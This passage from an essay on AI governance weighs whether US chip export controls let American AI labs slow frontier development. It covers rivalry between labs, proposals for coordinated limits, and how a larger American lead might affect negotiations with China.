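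Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei supports the three chip bills before Congress. The AI Overwatch Act's ban would last at least 18 months, long enough to cover a one-year slowdown. Without such a law, labs have less basis for planning. In *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December, Rhodium Group describes American policy as caught between making deals with China and strictly enforcing controls, and expects a policy between the two.

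Anthropic announced its delay 11 days after the new rule on overseas data centres took effect, but the timing is only weak evidence that tighter controls had made it more relaxed about China. The delayed run was planned for November, so Anthropic had probably been discussing the delay before the rule came out, and Amodei didn't mention the rule as a reason. Dearnaley suspects that American labs worry less about China now because they have made distillation harder.

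### The rival across town

American labs also race each other, and chip controls don't slow any of them down. Suppose Anthropic is nine months ahead of the best Chinese lab and two months ahead of OpenAI. Even if stricter controls doubled its lead over China to 18 months, Anthropic could slow down by only two months before OpenAI caught up.

*Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) blames the danger on a few barely regulated companies competing for customers and investors' money. Karpf notes that Anthropic is winning that competition while its chief executive calls for a slowdown. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support international work on ways to slow AI development. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone.

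Amodei accepts much of this. His plan calls for labs in democracies to agree on limits together, and he notes that some forms of coordination would need government support because of legal obstacles. The White House Accord set no such limits, and in Gan's model one lab's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

Chip controls could still matter if American labs agreed to slow down, because their shared lead over China would determine how much they could slow. Without an agreement, a longer lead mostly goes unused or gives the labs more freedom to compete with one another.

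A lab may also use its lead to go faster. Anthropic's strategy is to show that a careful company can succeed, so that others copy its safety practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "Race to the Top" and admits that the strategy works better for the leading company and that being ahead speeds up the field. Mowshowitz objects that the strategy encourages others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices.

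OpenAI's Superalignment team is a discouraging precedent. OpenAI had a clear lead in 2023 and promised compute for safety, but according to Leike it put products first. Its 2026 pauses are more encouraging, though only after two sets of incidents prompted them.

Leads may also be too short to plan around under any policy. Abiri cites a fall in the performance gap between American and Chinese models from 9% to 2% in 13 months. He uses it to argue against giving up safety rules for speed, because the advantage would soon be gone. But if leads disappear that fast, labs also can't build one up and then use the time for safety work. Amodei's more recent estimate of a lead of up to a year suggests that the gap has not closed, though test scores and months of delay measure different things.

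### What a larger lead does to talks with China

Anthropic believes China is most likely to cooperate on safety when the United States is far ahead. China might then have more to gain from an agreement, and American labs would have less to lose by slowing down.

Bauschard gives reasons to expect the opposite. If a large American lead made Chinese leaders think American companies were about to gain a permanent advantage, they might act before it was too late. He cites a 2025 report that warned of sabotage or even a move against Taiwan, where most advanced AI chips come from. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China won't accept a deal that keeps it in second place for good. He wants the United States to threaten to restrict trade in order to get a mutual agreement.

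Such a threat works only if China believes that Washington will carry it out and will stop once there is a deal. Frequent reversals make both harder to believe. A Chinese negotiator who has watched the H20 go from banned to permitted in three months might reasonably wait for the next change instead of making a concession.

China may also be racing less hard than American labs assume. Lawfare calls Beijing's discouragement of H200 purchases the clearest sign that China isn't in an all-out sprint, since a country that wanted the best models above all else would take the better chip. Beijing might instead be accepting slower progress now to become independent of American suppliers later. Either way, American labs could probably slow down somewhat in the short term without falling behind.

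Chip controls haven't prevented all cooperation between the United States and China. In September 2026, with the main American controls still in force, the White House and China agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. The hotline is a much smaller commitment than a promise to slow down, which neither government has made.
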